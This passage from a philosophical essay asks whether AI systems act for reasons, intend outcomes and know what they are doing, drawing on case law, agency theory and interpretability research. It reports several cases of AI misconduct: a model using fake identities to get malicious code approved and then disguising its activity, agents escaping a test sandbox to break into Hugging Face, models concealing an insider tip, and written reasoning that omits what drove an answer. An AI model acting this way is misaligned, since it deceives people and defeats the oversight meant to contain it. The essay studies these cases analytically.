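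The court accepted the trial judge's findings that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, that he had reduced it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and that he had not thought there was a real possibility that anyone would pay it. The court also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That alone might have defeated the main version of the defence. Quoine therefore lost its appeal on breach of contract, although it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

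According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), four judges formed the majority and the fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's reasoning does not extend easily to systems that learn. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. It added that such a program does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop its own responses. Both descriptions fit Boonen's program, but a program can fit the first without fitting the second. A neural network with frozen weights, run without random choices, also gives the same output for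 the same input, even though nobody wrote its responses.

Suppose that B2C2 had used a network trained by reinforcement learning, and that the network had learned to ask for enormous prices whenever there were few other offers, because this occasionally made a huge profit. It would have learned to exploit other people's mistakes, though perhaps nobody at B2C2 had ever thought of doing so. What the programmers were thinking might then not explain the price. A court could instead ask what the developers knew about the behaviour their rewards would encourage, or whether the operators had noticed the pattern and let it continue. The rule about later knowledge would cover the operators with little change. Mance's question would be even easier to apply to a learned system, because it does not depend on what the programmer was thinking.

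## Do AI systems have states that work as reasons and intentions?

Even if nobody's thinking explained the prices that a trading network had learned to ask, it would not follow that the network had a reason of its own. According to the causal theory of action, it would have one only if it had:

- states that represent how things are, as beliefs do;
- states that set ends, as desires and intentions do;
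- outputs that both kinds of state cause and guide in virtue of their content, meaning what they are about.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) takes a similar definition from List, in which an intentional agent has both kinds of state and acts on the basis of them. The words "in virtue of their content" exclude deviant causal chains, such as the one that loosened the climber's grip.

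A thermostat comes close to meeting these conditions. Its metal strip registers the temperature, its dial sets a goal, and together they turn on the heater. But the thermostat can use this information only to control the heater. A driver who believes a van is behind him can use that belief to warn the van's driver, race him or note down his number plate. So one test of whether a state is a belief is whether it combines with different desires to produce different actions.

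### Looking ahead

Some programs pass this test because their designers built them to. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze that contains cheese and an electric shock. The agent can try an arm immediately or look at a cue first. It stores probabilities for the hidden state of the maze separately from its preferences about what it will observe. Reversing its preferences about cheese and shock would make it choose the other arm, even if its beliefs stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues compare this to Davidson's view, because an observer can trace each move to the belief-like and desire-like states that produced it.

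Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some systems trained by reinforcement learning also act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to search forward. In the game with the key and the chest, a system like DQN learns and stores a high value for picking up the key, but it does not represent what the key is good for. A system that searches forward represents what each move leads to and how good the result is. It calculates that taking the key makes it possible to open the chest, that opening the chest earns 10 points, and that leaving the key earns nothing, so it takes the key.

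The two systems behave differently when the game changes. Suppose both learn that opening the chest now deducts 10 points. The system that searches forward can leave the key alone on its next attempt. The other will probably keep picking it up until more practice lowers the stored value. Psychologists call the first kind of control goal-directed and the second habitual.

If the goal is to score points, the fact that the key opens the chest counts in favour of picking it up. The forward-searching system represents this fact and makes the move because of it, so Butlin says it acts for a reason. The value it gives to opening the chest is like a pro attitude, and its prediction is like the belief that completes a primary reason. The content of these states also affects what the system does, since a different prediction would have led to a different move.

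Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin has established only goal-directed control. When a woman reaches for a cup, parts of her brain may predict the results of possible movements and select a movement. These calculations are not her reasons, since she is not aware of them and cannot reflect on them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some less sophisticated way.

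The example of reaching for a cup is a good objection, but it does not justify such a demanding condition. Toddlers seldom examine their reasons, yet they reach for biscuits on purpose. The account of belief that Dung borrows from Newen and Starzak may be enough. It requires a system to be able to separate information from any particular motive, combine it with other information and motives, and revise it in light of evidence. A prediction about where a hand will land is of little use except for reaching. A program that searches forward in one game does somewhat better, because it could use its knowledge of keys for another goal in the same game. It still falls far short of the driver who knows about the van.

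Acting for reasons is one of five dimensions on which Dung compares agents, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help) and planning. Bacteria have a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but they do not plan or act for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has almost no efficacy but scores highly on the other four dimensions. According to Dung, language models that only return text have no efficacy. AI agents that edit files and send messages have more, but this does not bring them closer to acting for reasons, since a washing machine also affects the world without much help.

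### What the choice depended on

The designers of language models did not build in a separate store of beliefs or preferences, so researchers have to find evidence of them in other ways. One approach is to ask which outcomes a choice depended on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to define the intention *with which* a system acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other choice just as good for her. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

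The formal definition uses a causal model with chance events, a decision and a utility U, which measures how good the result is for the agent. A policy π is a rule for making the decision, and a setting is one way the chance events could turn out. An agent following π intentionally causes an outcome O in the actual setting if:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y, and the actual setting belongs to a set of settings W. (If Y has several members, each can have its own W.)
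2. There is an alternative policy π̂ for which

   E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W]

3. No smaller Y or W satisfies this inequality.

E is the average utility over all settings, weighted by their probabilities. "Fixed" means the outcomes are what they would have been if the agent had followed π.

Ward and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends videos. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. A user watches a video if it suits her taste or is addictive. The program gets a utility of 1 if she watches and 0 otherwise. Its policy is always to show something addictive, so everybody watches and its average utility is 1.

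By contrast, always showing comedy has an average utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If drama lovers were guaranteed to watch whatever the program shows them, always showing comedy would have an average utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is as good as showing addictive videos. No smaller guarantee would make it as good, so the program intends drama lovers to watch. The same calculation for always showing drama implies that the program also intends comedy lovers to watch.

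Suppose the addictive videos also make people sleep badly, and their bad sleep does not affect the program's utility. If bad sleep were guaranteed, always showing comedy would still have an average utility of 0.5, so the program does not intend to ruin anyone's sleep. The program could also have matched each video to the user's taste, for an average utility of 1 without any guarantee. The definition therefore identifies no intention that explains why the program chose addictive videos over suitable ones. Similarly, von Wright's inference explained why the cyclist signalled but not why she used her left arm.

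The definition depends on the agent's own picture of the world, which helps with Chisholm's example of the killer who unknowingly runs over his intended victim. In the killer's picture, the pedestrian and the victim are two different people, so he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. The climber's case is harder, because he knows whose death would result from loosening his hold, and he wants that death. We can exclude his case by saying that the slipping of his hand was not a decision, but the definition takes for granted which events are decisions, so we can use it to identify what an agent was aiming at only once we know that the agent chose something.

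Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it would change its policy were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always follows the best policy available, however the situation changes, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it gave advice about aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help.

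They also gave GPT-4 the goal of getting a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but continued when he said "apple". But the test fails in another case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model translated the instructions in order to teach him. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. A change in behaviour shows that something about the situation mattered, but not necessarily the outcome, because the intervention may have changed other things too.

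### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can also look inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks possible rhymes for a line of a poem before it begins the line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead start the line without a rhyme and choose one only at the end.

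Researchers trained a simplified stand-in for a language model, made of 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They used it to trace which features led the model to produce a particular word, then tested the result by changing those features' activity in the original model.

In the researchers' main example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They could also make the line end in "green" by suppressing the features for both words and strengthening a "green" feature, but only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model's line ended 70 per cent of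 the time with the word they had added.

This is close to what a causal theorist would hope to find. The state at the line break represents a word the model has not yet produced, makes that word more likely, and influences the words leading up to it. In the example, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Unlike the climber's nerves, these states have effects that match their content, since a different planned word leads to a different line.

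However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later studies of other models have had mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

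They found both in Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion adjustable values. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" activated features for "accountant", and these features made "an" more likely than it would otherwise have been as the next word, instead of "a". Switching them off made "an" less likely. In smaller models that wrongly gave "a" the higher probability, raising such features to five times their usual activity made "an" much more likely.

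Couplets were harder. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for rhymes without intervention. But the words before the rhyme did not seem to prepare for it. With the new rhyme still strengthened, the model was about as likely to use it to complete the original line as to complete the line written under the intervention. In most cases, the model retrieved the rhyme only near the end of the line.

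Other researchers have looked for the coming rhyme with probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break and the last word of the first line than from positions within the second line. This suggests planning, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that only produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan. Interventions are better evidence. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that they worked at the line break in some models, including Gemma 3 27B, and that measures of planning increased with a model's size and with training to follow instructions.

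In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four small open models. Strengthening a word there made it the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin does not think this refutes the original study, because his models were much smaller and he had to find the relevant features by a different method.

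So at least one model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes the line to reach it, though many smaller models do not. This doesn't show that the model intends to end the line with "rabbit". People also prepare words before they say them, usually without noticing, and Dung's objection about reaching for a cup applies here too. A planned word would be better evidence of intention if the same state also affected what the model did in other tasks.

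### Concealing a tip

Deception requires more than planning a word, because a deceiver chooses what to say for its effect on someone else's beliefs. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

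Shkolnikov (2026) warns in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that an output can look deceptive without having a deceptive cause. Suppose one coin toss determines whether a program trades on inside information, and another determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, the program will make the trade and not admit it, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone.

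Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He asked them to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten. The models had not made a secret choice, because every run had exactly the same text and internal state up to that point. When he instead stated a secret choice in the prompt and later asked for it, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. So they could keep to a choice they were given, but the instruction to choose had not made them form one.

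He next measured the probabilities a model gave to different answers before the software picked one at random. In some cases the software picked the false answer, rather like a slip of the tongue, even though the model had given the true one a much higher probability.

His most important experiment concerns a fictional trading system called Alpha, which trades on a secret tip and must then tell its manager, Amy, whether it had inside information. In one of two versions, Amy already knows about the tip. The models favoured concealing the tip more when she did not know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though neither answer brought financial gain. This is evidence that what Amy knew affected the answer, and that the models were not simply inclined to say "no".

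But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was positive, and only 8 and 1 when it was negative. A person intent on misleading Amy would adapt their answer to the wording, so this weakens the case for a stable intention to deceive.

Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. This increased concealment of the tip when concealment preserved Alpha's gains, but also slightly increased it when concealment lost them. The result is only exploratory, because his checks suggested that the models did not reliably represent the payoffs. If the result holds, the stated objective influenced the answer without guiding it, much as the climber's desire loosened his grip without his choosing to let go. Perhaps the mention of maximising returns just led the models to write like a dishonest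 trader.

Finally, he compared giving the models a motive for concealment with telling them outright to conceal the tip. The instruction increased concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that his experiments found causes relevant to deception but could not show that the objective was the model's own, because it could always have come from the prompt or from training.

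Shkolnikov compares this missing step to Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, but Davidson asked whether a reason caused the action, not where the reason came from. An employee who lies to a customer because her boss wants the sale still acts intentionally, as does the soldier who takes his goals from other people. For the causal theory, the more serious problem is that the models' preferences did not reliably follow the content of the objective, wherever it came from.

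### Why did the agents break in?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

This raises Davidson's challenge, because either motive would have favoured the break-in, just as wanting to meet Carol and wanting to meet Steve both favoured Amelie's trip to Chicago. For a causal theorist, METR is right only if states representing the scorer as something to understand produced and guided the attack. Von Wright would accept the explanation that best fits all of the agents' conduct. Sehon would ask whether the agents would have gone elsewhere if the information about the scorer had been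 there.

Shkolnikov says the incident is strong evidence of capability but not of malicious agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and ordinary software kept the agents working on it. This is a reasonable warning about malice, but it leaves the question of motives open. Understanding the scorer and stealing the answers are both ways to do well on a test, so the instruction to do well does not explain why the agents pursued one and not the other.

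### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks looking for agency in language models at all is a mistake. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. In his view, language models meet neither condition. A program that samples from a model's probabilities can produce different outputs from the same prompt, but Keshet says this randomness is not a choice, because nothing endorses one output over another.

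He is right that randomness does not produce agency, but it does not rule agency out. A woman who wants a quick Italian meal may toss a coin to decide between two Italian restaurants. Her reasons explain why she goes to an Italian restaurant, though not why she goes to that one. Similarly, a model may narrow thousands of tokens down to two before the software samples one. Developers can also remove the randomness and always take the most probable token, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the line about the rabbit. If the model has anything like a reason, we should look for it in how the model computes the probabilities.

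If sampling picks a token that the model gave a low probability, and the model then corrects the mistake, the passage as a whole may still be under the model's guidance even though that token was an accident. In the same way, a speaker who corrects a slip of the tongue is still in control of her sentence.

Keshet also emphasises that models learn to predict the next token of human text, and says they do not sample during training. But models trained by reinforcement learning, such as R1-Zero, do sample their own outputs in training and learn from the results. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on a model to plan, because it has to continue from text it generated itself.

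Keshet considers several objections. A follower of Dennett might say that models are agents because we can predict them well by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Keshet replies that a description can be useful for prediction without being true. Others might say that free will requires only the right sort of response to reasons. He accepts this but denies that models respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. That reply assumes that a process governed by statistical correlations cannot also be a response to reasons. Neurons also follow physical laws without understanding anything, and Goldman's answer to Malcolm explains why this does not prevent people from acting for reasons.

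His example of promises is more convincing. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. A person who did this would seem not to mean what she said. But a lack of lasting commitments counts more against responsibility than against action. A toddler who reaches for a biscuit is acting, though she has made no commitments and is not to blame for much. So even if Keshet is right that models are not responsible for anything, he could be wrong that they never choose. The inconsistency may also arise because the two conversations share nothing except the model, in which case the model may be the wrong candidate for an agent.

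### The model, the character and the tools

When a prompt tells a model that it is Alpha, a trading system, the agent could be the model, the character Alpha, or the whole system of model, stored text and tools that places the orders. Shkolnikov tried to separate the first two by telling the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately, then putting the two objectives in conflict. Both had some effect on the answers, but the model's own score had a larger one (about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma, and 11 versus 3 for Qwen). These results were also exploratory, and he notes that the stakes for Alpha and for the model were not comparable. The prompt supplied both objectives, so the experiment does not show that either belonged to the model in a deeper sense.

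If anything in an AI system has intentions, it is a particular *run* of the model, with its own record of the conversation, rather than the model itself. The model's weights are a file, and a company may have thousands of runs going at once. One run may be trying to lower the price of a house for the buyer while another tries to raise it for the seller. If both aims belonged to the model, we would have to say, oddly, that one agent was negotiating against itself.

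The character alone is not enough either. When a model writes a story in which Alpha lies to Amy, nobody has lied to anyone. But if the same text goes through a tool that sends emails, a real manager may believe it. An actor who hands a colleague a "poisoned" cup on stage is normally only pretending to poison him. If he knows that the poison is real, he poisons his colleague intentionally, even if he follows the script exactly. For a model playing Alpha, it therefore matters whether the states that produce the email represent the manager as real. The run of the model sends the email, even though a description of Alpha's aims may be the best summary of what that run is doing.

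Tools and stored text also affect which aims a run can have. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring an AI system for its purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. They argue that developers can raise or lower these scores by changing the system's memory, planning and access to tools. Nobody has yet validated the scores, and the proposal concerns behaviour that resembles intention, whatever causes it. But it seems right that a system that loses its record after every message cannot carry out a week-long plan, however capable its model is.

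Shkolnikov argues instead that if a system stops pursuing its task when developers remove the software that runs the model in a loop, the objective came from outside the model. This does not follow, because memory and tools may be part of how an agent pursues an aim without being where the aim comes from. A forgetful man may stop looking for a new flat if he loses his appointment diary, but his aim of finding one did not come from the diary.

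Sometimes a system persists because of the software around the model. Suppose a model outputs that it has finished a program, a separate check finds an error, and the software prompts the model to continue. Suppose this happens forty times. The system keeps going because a programmer wrote the loop, and we do not need to suppose that the model is determined to succeed. But what the model tries on the forty-first attempt may depend on its representations of the earlier failures and the intended result. If it then changes a line of code, that change could be an action on the causal theory, even though starting again was not.

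## Can a machine know what it is doing and follow a rule?

On the causal theory, a model's change to a line of code might be an action if the right states produced it. Anscombe would ask instead whether the model knows it is changing the line, in the way people know what they are doing. Melden would ask whether the model has learned a practice in which that change counts as a repair.

### The shopper and the detective

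Anscombe explains practical knowledge with the example of a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. But suppose "butter" is on both lists and the man has margarine in his basket. The detective's record is wrong, and he should change "butter" to "margarine". The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing his list.

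An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man says to himself "Now I press button A" and presses button B. What he said was false, but the mistake was in what he did. If he had said "I'm going to be sick" and then felt better, the mistake would have been in his prediction.

Anscombe borrows from Aquinas the claim that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she means at least a *formal* cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, so the claim need not be a concession to Davidson. The man at the pump is intentionally filling the cistern only because he understands what he is doing as filling it. Scholars still dispute whether she also thought this understanding produces his movements.

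They also dispute whether people always have such knowledge. Suppose the man knows that several of the cisterns he might be filling are broken, but not which ones, and the one he is filling happens to be sound. He seems to be filling it intentionally, although he can only say that he thinks he is filling it. Davidson required only that an agent know what he is doing under at least one description that makes it intentional. The man meets this requirement because he knows he is pumping.

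Other philosophers deny that practical knowledge is a special kind of knowledge. According to Sarah Paul, we know our intentions and quickly infer, without noticing, that we are carrying them out. Peter Carruthers thinks we know our own actions in the same way that we know other people's, but with much more evidence. If Carruthers is right, a machine that closely monitored its own outputs might know them in much the same way as we know our actions.

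### What would count as a machine's knowing?

Suppose an AI agent outputs "I am deleting the duplicate photographs". It might have produced this sentence by reading the record of its own commands, as the detective would, or by predicting its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict what they would do in imaginary situations, and each model predicted itself better than other models trained to predict it did. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that each model is most similar to itself. But even a perfect prediction would be like the detective's list, only written in advance. A man who knows that he always picks up margarine when he is tired may predict that he will do it again today, without intending to.

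For the agent to have practical knowledge, its understanding of what it is doing would have to be the standard by which its deletions are judged. To test this, suppose a fault in the delete command removes an original photograph along with the copies. If the agent reads the result and restores the original, it treats the deletion as the mistake. If it only changes its report to "I have deleted some photographs", it treats the report as the mistake, like a detective correcting his record to match what happened.

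This test is not sufficient, because a thermostat would pass it by changing the room's temperature to match its dial. The thermostat does not understand that it is heating a room, and it cannot say why it is. A shopper knows that he is buying butter, and he can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying that he is going to bake a cake.

Prediction training changes a language model to fit existing text, much as a detective's list is made to fit what a shopper buys. But when the finished model writes an answer, its probabilities shape the text, so they work more like the shopper's own list, which guides the purchases. The common claim that a language model only predicts the next word is therefore right about its training but not about its writing. A further question is what the model does when a word appears that it was not about to produce.

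### Words placed in a model's mouth

Users can sometimes write the beginning of a model's answer, and the model then continues as if it had written those words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether models can tell words they meant from words someone else supplied. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025, with a short account, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

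Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with it. To test whether the model instead relied on what it had been about to say, Lindsey altered its earlier internal activity. He recorded the activity just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before "bread" appeared. This made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to deny that the word was its own. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up an explanation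 of why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check whether any interference would produce the effect, he compared it with adding the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the matching pattern after "bread" had appeared did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

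In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley reported something similar in people. A participant and a partner together moved a pointer over a picture of small objects. The partner was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. She was more inclined to say she had intended the stop if she heard the word one or five seconds before it than if she heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

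In both experiments, the subject claimed to have meant something because it matched an earlier state, although that state had not produced it. This is not practical knowledge, since the model did not produce "bread". But the experiment shows that a model can use an earlier state to judge whether an output was its own. Normally, that state would also have helped to produce the output, so the model would have better grounds for claiming to have meant it. Even then, the model would be checking afterwards, like a shopper who finds margarine in his bag at home and looks at his list to see whether he meant to buy it. Practical knowledge, in Anscombe's sense, is what the shopper knows about his action while he is reaching for the butter.

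### Noticing a thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might implant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the publicly released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an implant. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the implant before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the implant from its own words. The result depended heavily on the question. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the implant.

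Researchers have since found the effect in other models, but they disagree about what it involves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something odd has happened even when they cannot reliably identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether even accurate detection involves a representation of the model's own state, or only a sensitivity to irregularity that the model then reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish interference with their internal states from a change in the text they receive, which would suggest that their knowledge of those states is limited.

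The ability does not seem to come from prediction training alone. According to Macar, who co-led *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), it is absent in models that have had only that training and appears when developers train them further on people's preferences between answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies one internal component that influences whether a model reports an implant and another that influences where the model says it occurred. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the disturbance directly triggers the words of the report. The model could still be detecting an anomaly first and then working out where it was.

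Developers can also train models for this ability. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter model to detect 95.5 per cent of implants with no false alarms. It objects that such training may install a new mechanism for one task and so tell us little about what other models can do.

Even perfect detection would matter little to the question about action, because noticing a thought is a kind of inward observation. A shopper knows that he is buying butter without examining his thoughts or looking in his basket.

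Another of Lindsey's experiments comes a little closer to practical knowledge. He told models to think about something, such as aquariums, while they wrote out an unrelated sentence. Their internal activity represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the difference faded before the last stage of processing, where it could have affected the words. If a model could also say "I am thinking about aquariums" because it was following that instruction, rather than because it had detected the activity, this would be more like practical knowledge. But Lindsey measured the activity without asking the models to report it.

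### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so it could guide the answer as a shopping list guides a shopper. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether it does by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answer often changed on some sets of questions but usually stayed the same on others, where it mostly did not depend on what the model had written.

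A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the right answer was always option A, or had the user suggest an answer. Both changes biased the models' answers. The researchers checked 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures may not hold for later ones.

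"On the Biology of a Large Language Model," which found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examines how the model adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the total along one path and works out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This failure is less serious than it seems, because people can't describe what their neurons do when they add either. The missing hints are more worrying, because if the professor's opinion was the model's reason for its answer, the reasons it wrote down were not the ones it acted on.

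But people also do this. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 shoppers which was best. From left to right, the shoppers chose the pairs 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the time. None mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied it could have had an effect.

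In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some of those who were fooled gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking her earrings. Lindsey's models did better when they disowned "bread", though it is easier to spot an unrelated word in a sentence than to tell apart two faces one has just seen.

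These experiments do not show that the shoppers lacked practical knowledge. A shopper who pointed to the pair on the right knew that she was pointing to it, and that she was doing so to say which pair was best. She did not know why that pair appealed to her more than the others, but its position was a cause of her choice, like the face at the window in Anscombe's example, and not one of her reasons. So a model's failure to mention an influence on its answer does not show that it doesn't know what it is doing. But we have plenty of other evidence that shoppers know what they are doing, whereas the self-reports were supposed to be the evidence that models do.

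### Following a rule and conforming to it

A person can do what a rule requires without following it. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, describes a woman who comes to a crossroads, sees a sign pointing left, and turns left. At the same crossroads, a stranger who has never heard of signposts sees a plank with a tapered end and finds that it makes him decide to turn left. Both go the right way, but only the woman follows the sign. She could have followed it without thinking, so the difference does not seem to lie in anything that happened at the crossroads.

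In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses the same problem using the example of reading, by which he means only turning written words into spoken ones, with or without understanding. He imagines a teacher training people to be living reading-machines. A beginner looks at a word and happens to make the right sound. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then gets the next word right, and the next, until the teacher agrees that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks there is no answer to whether the pupil was already reading the first word, unless we make one up by deciding, say, that the first word someone reads is the first of fifty consecutive words he gets right.

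He considers whether a special experience distinguishes a reader from a lucky beginner. A drug might make someone feel he is reading familiar letters when he has never seen the marks before, but this would not mean that he was reading. A more useful test is what he does when the text changes. A man who has learned a Russian sentence by heart can pretend to read it from a page, but he will be stuck with a different page.

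Wittgenstein thought mechanical reading-machines were different. If a device turns marks into sounds, as a player piano does, we can say that it began to read when somebody connected certain wires. This is not true of a neural network. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small one to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. It first memorised those sums, and only much later got the others right. They examined the network and found that the mechanism for adding had formed gradually, well before the network improved on the other sums. Even someone who can see all the wiring may be unable to say which sum the network first worked out rather than recalled.

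Getting new cases right shows that a network has done more than memorise, but not that it follows a rule. A pocket calculator also gets new sums right. If a worn contact makes it show 13 for 7 + 5, we call this a mistake because people made the calculator for adding. Its standard of correctness, like its meaning, is therefore derived. Someone who follows a rule can recognise a mistake as a mistake. The woman at the crossroads would turn back if she found that she had misread the sign, whereas the stranger would have no reason to.

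### What it takes to make a move in chess

Davidson thought a computer could not play chess unless it had many concepts that have little to do with chess. A movement is a move in a game only if the player makes it intentionally and for a reason. The player must want to win, or at least understand what winning is. Someone who knows only what checkmate is does not understand winning, since chess is one of many things a person can win. So the player also needs the concepts of a rule, a game, and doing something for its own sake.

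Wanting to win also requires having other desires. In people, the desire to win competes with other things they value and weakens if they lose again and again. The chess computers Davidson had in mind had nothing that could compete with such a desire.

A father who lets his daughter win still understands winning, so playing to lose is not a counterexample to Davidson's view. Young children are a harder case for him, because a six-year-old may play chess quite well without being able to say what a rule is. Davidson could answer that she shows her grasp of rules in other ways, such as by complaining when her brother moves twice in a row.

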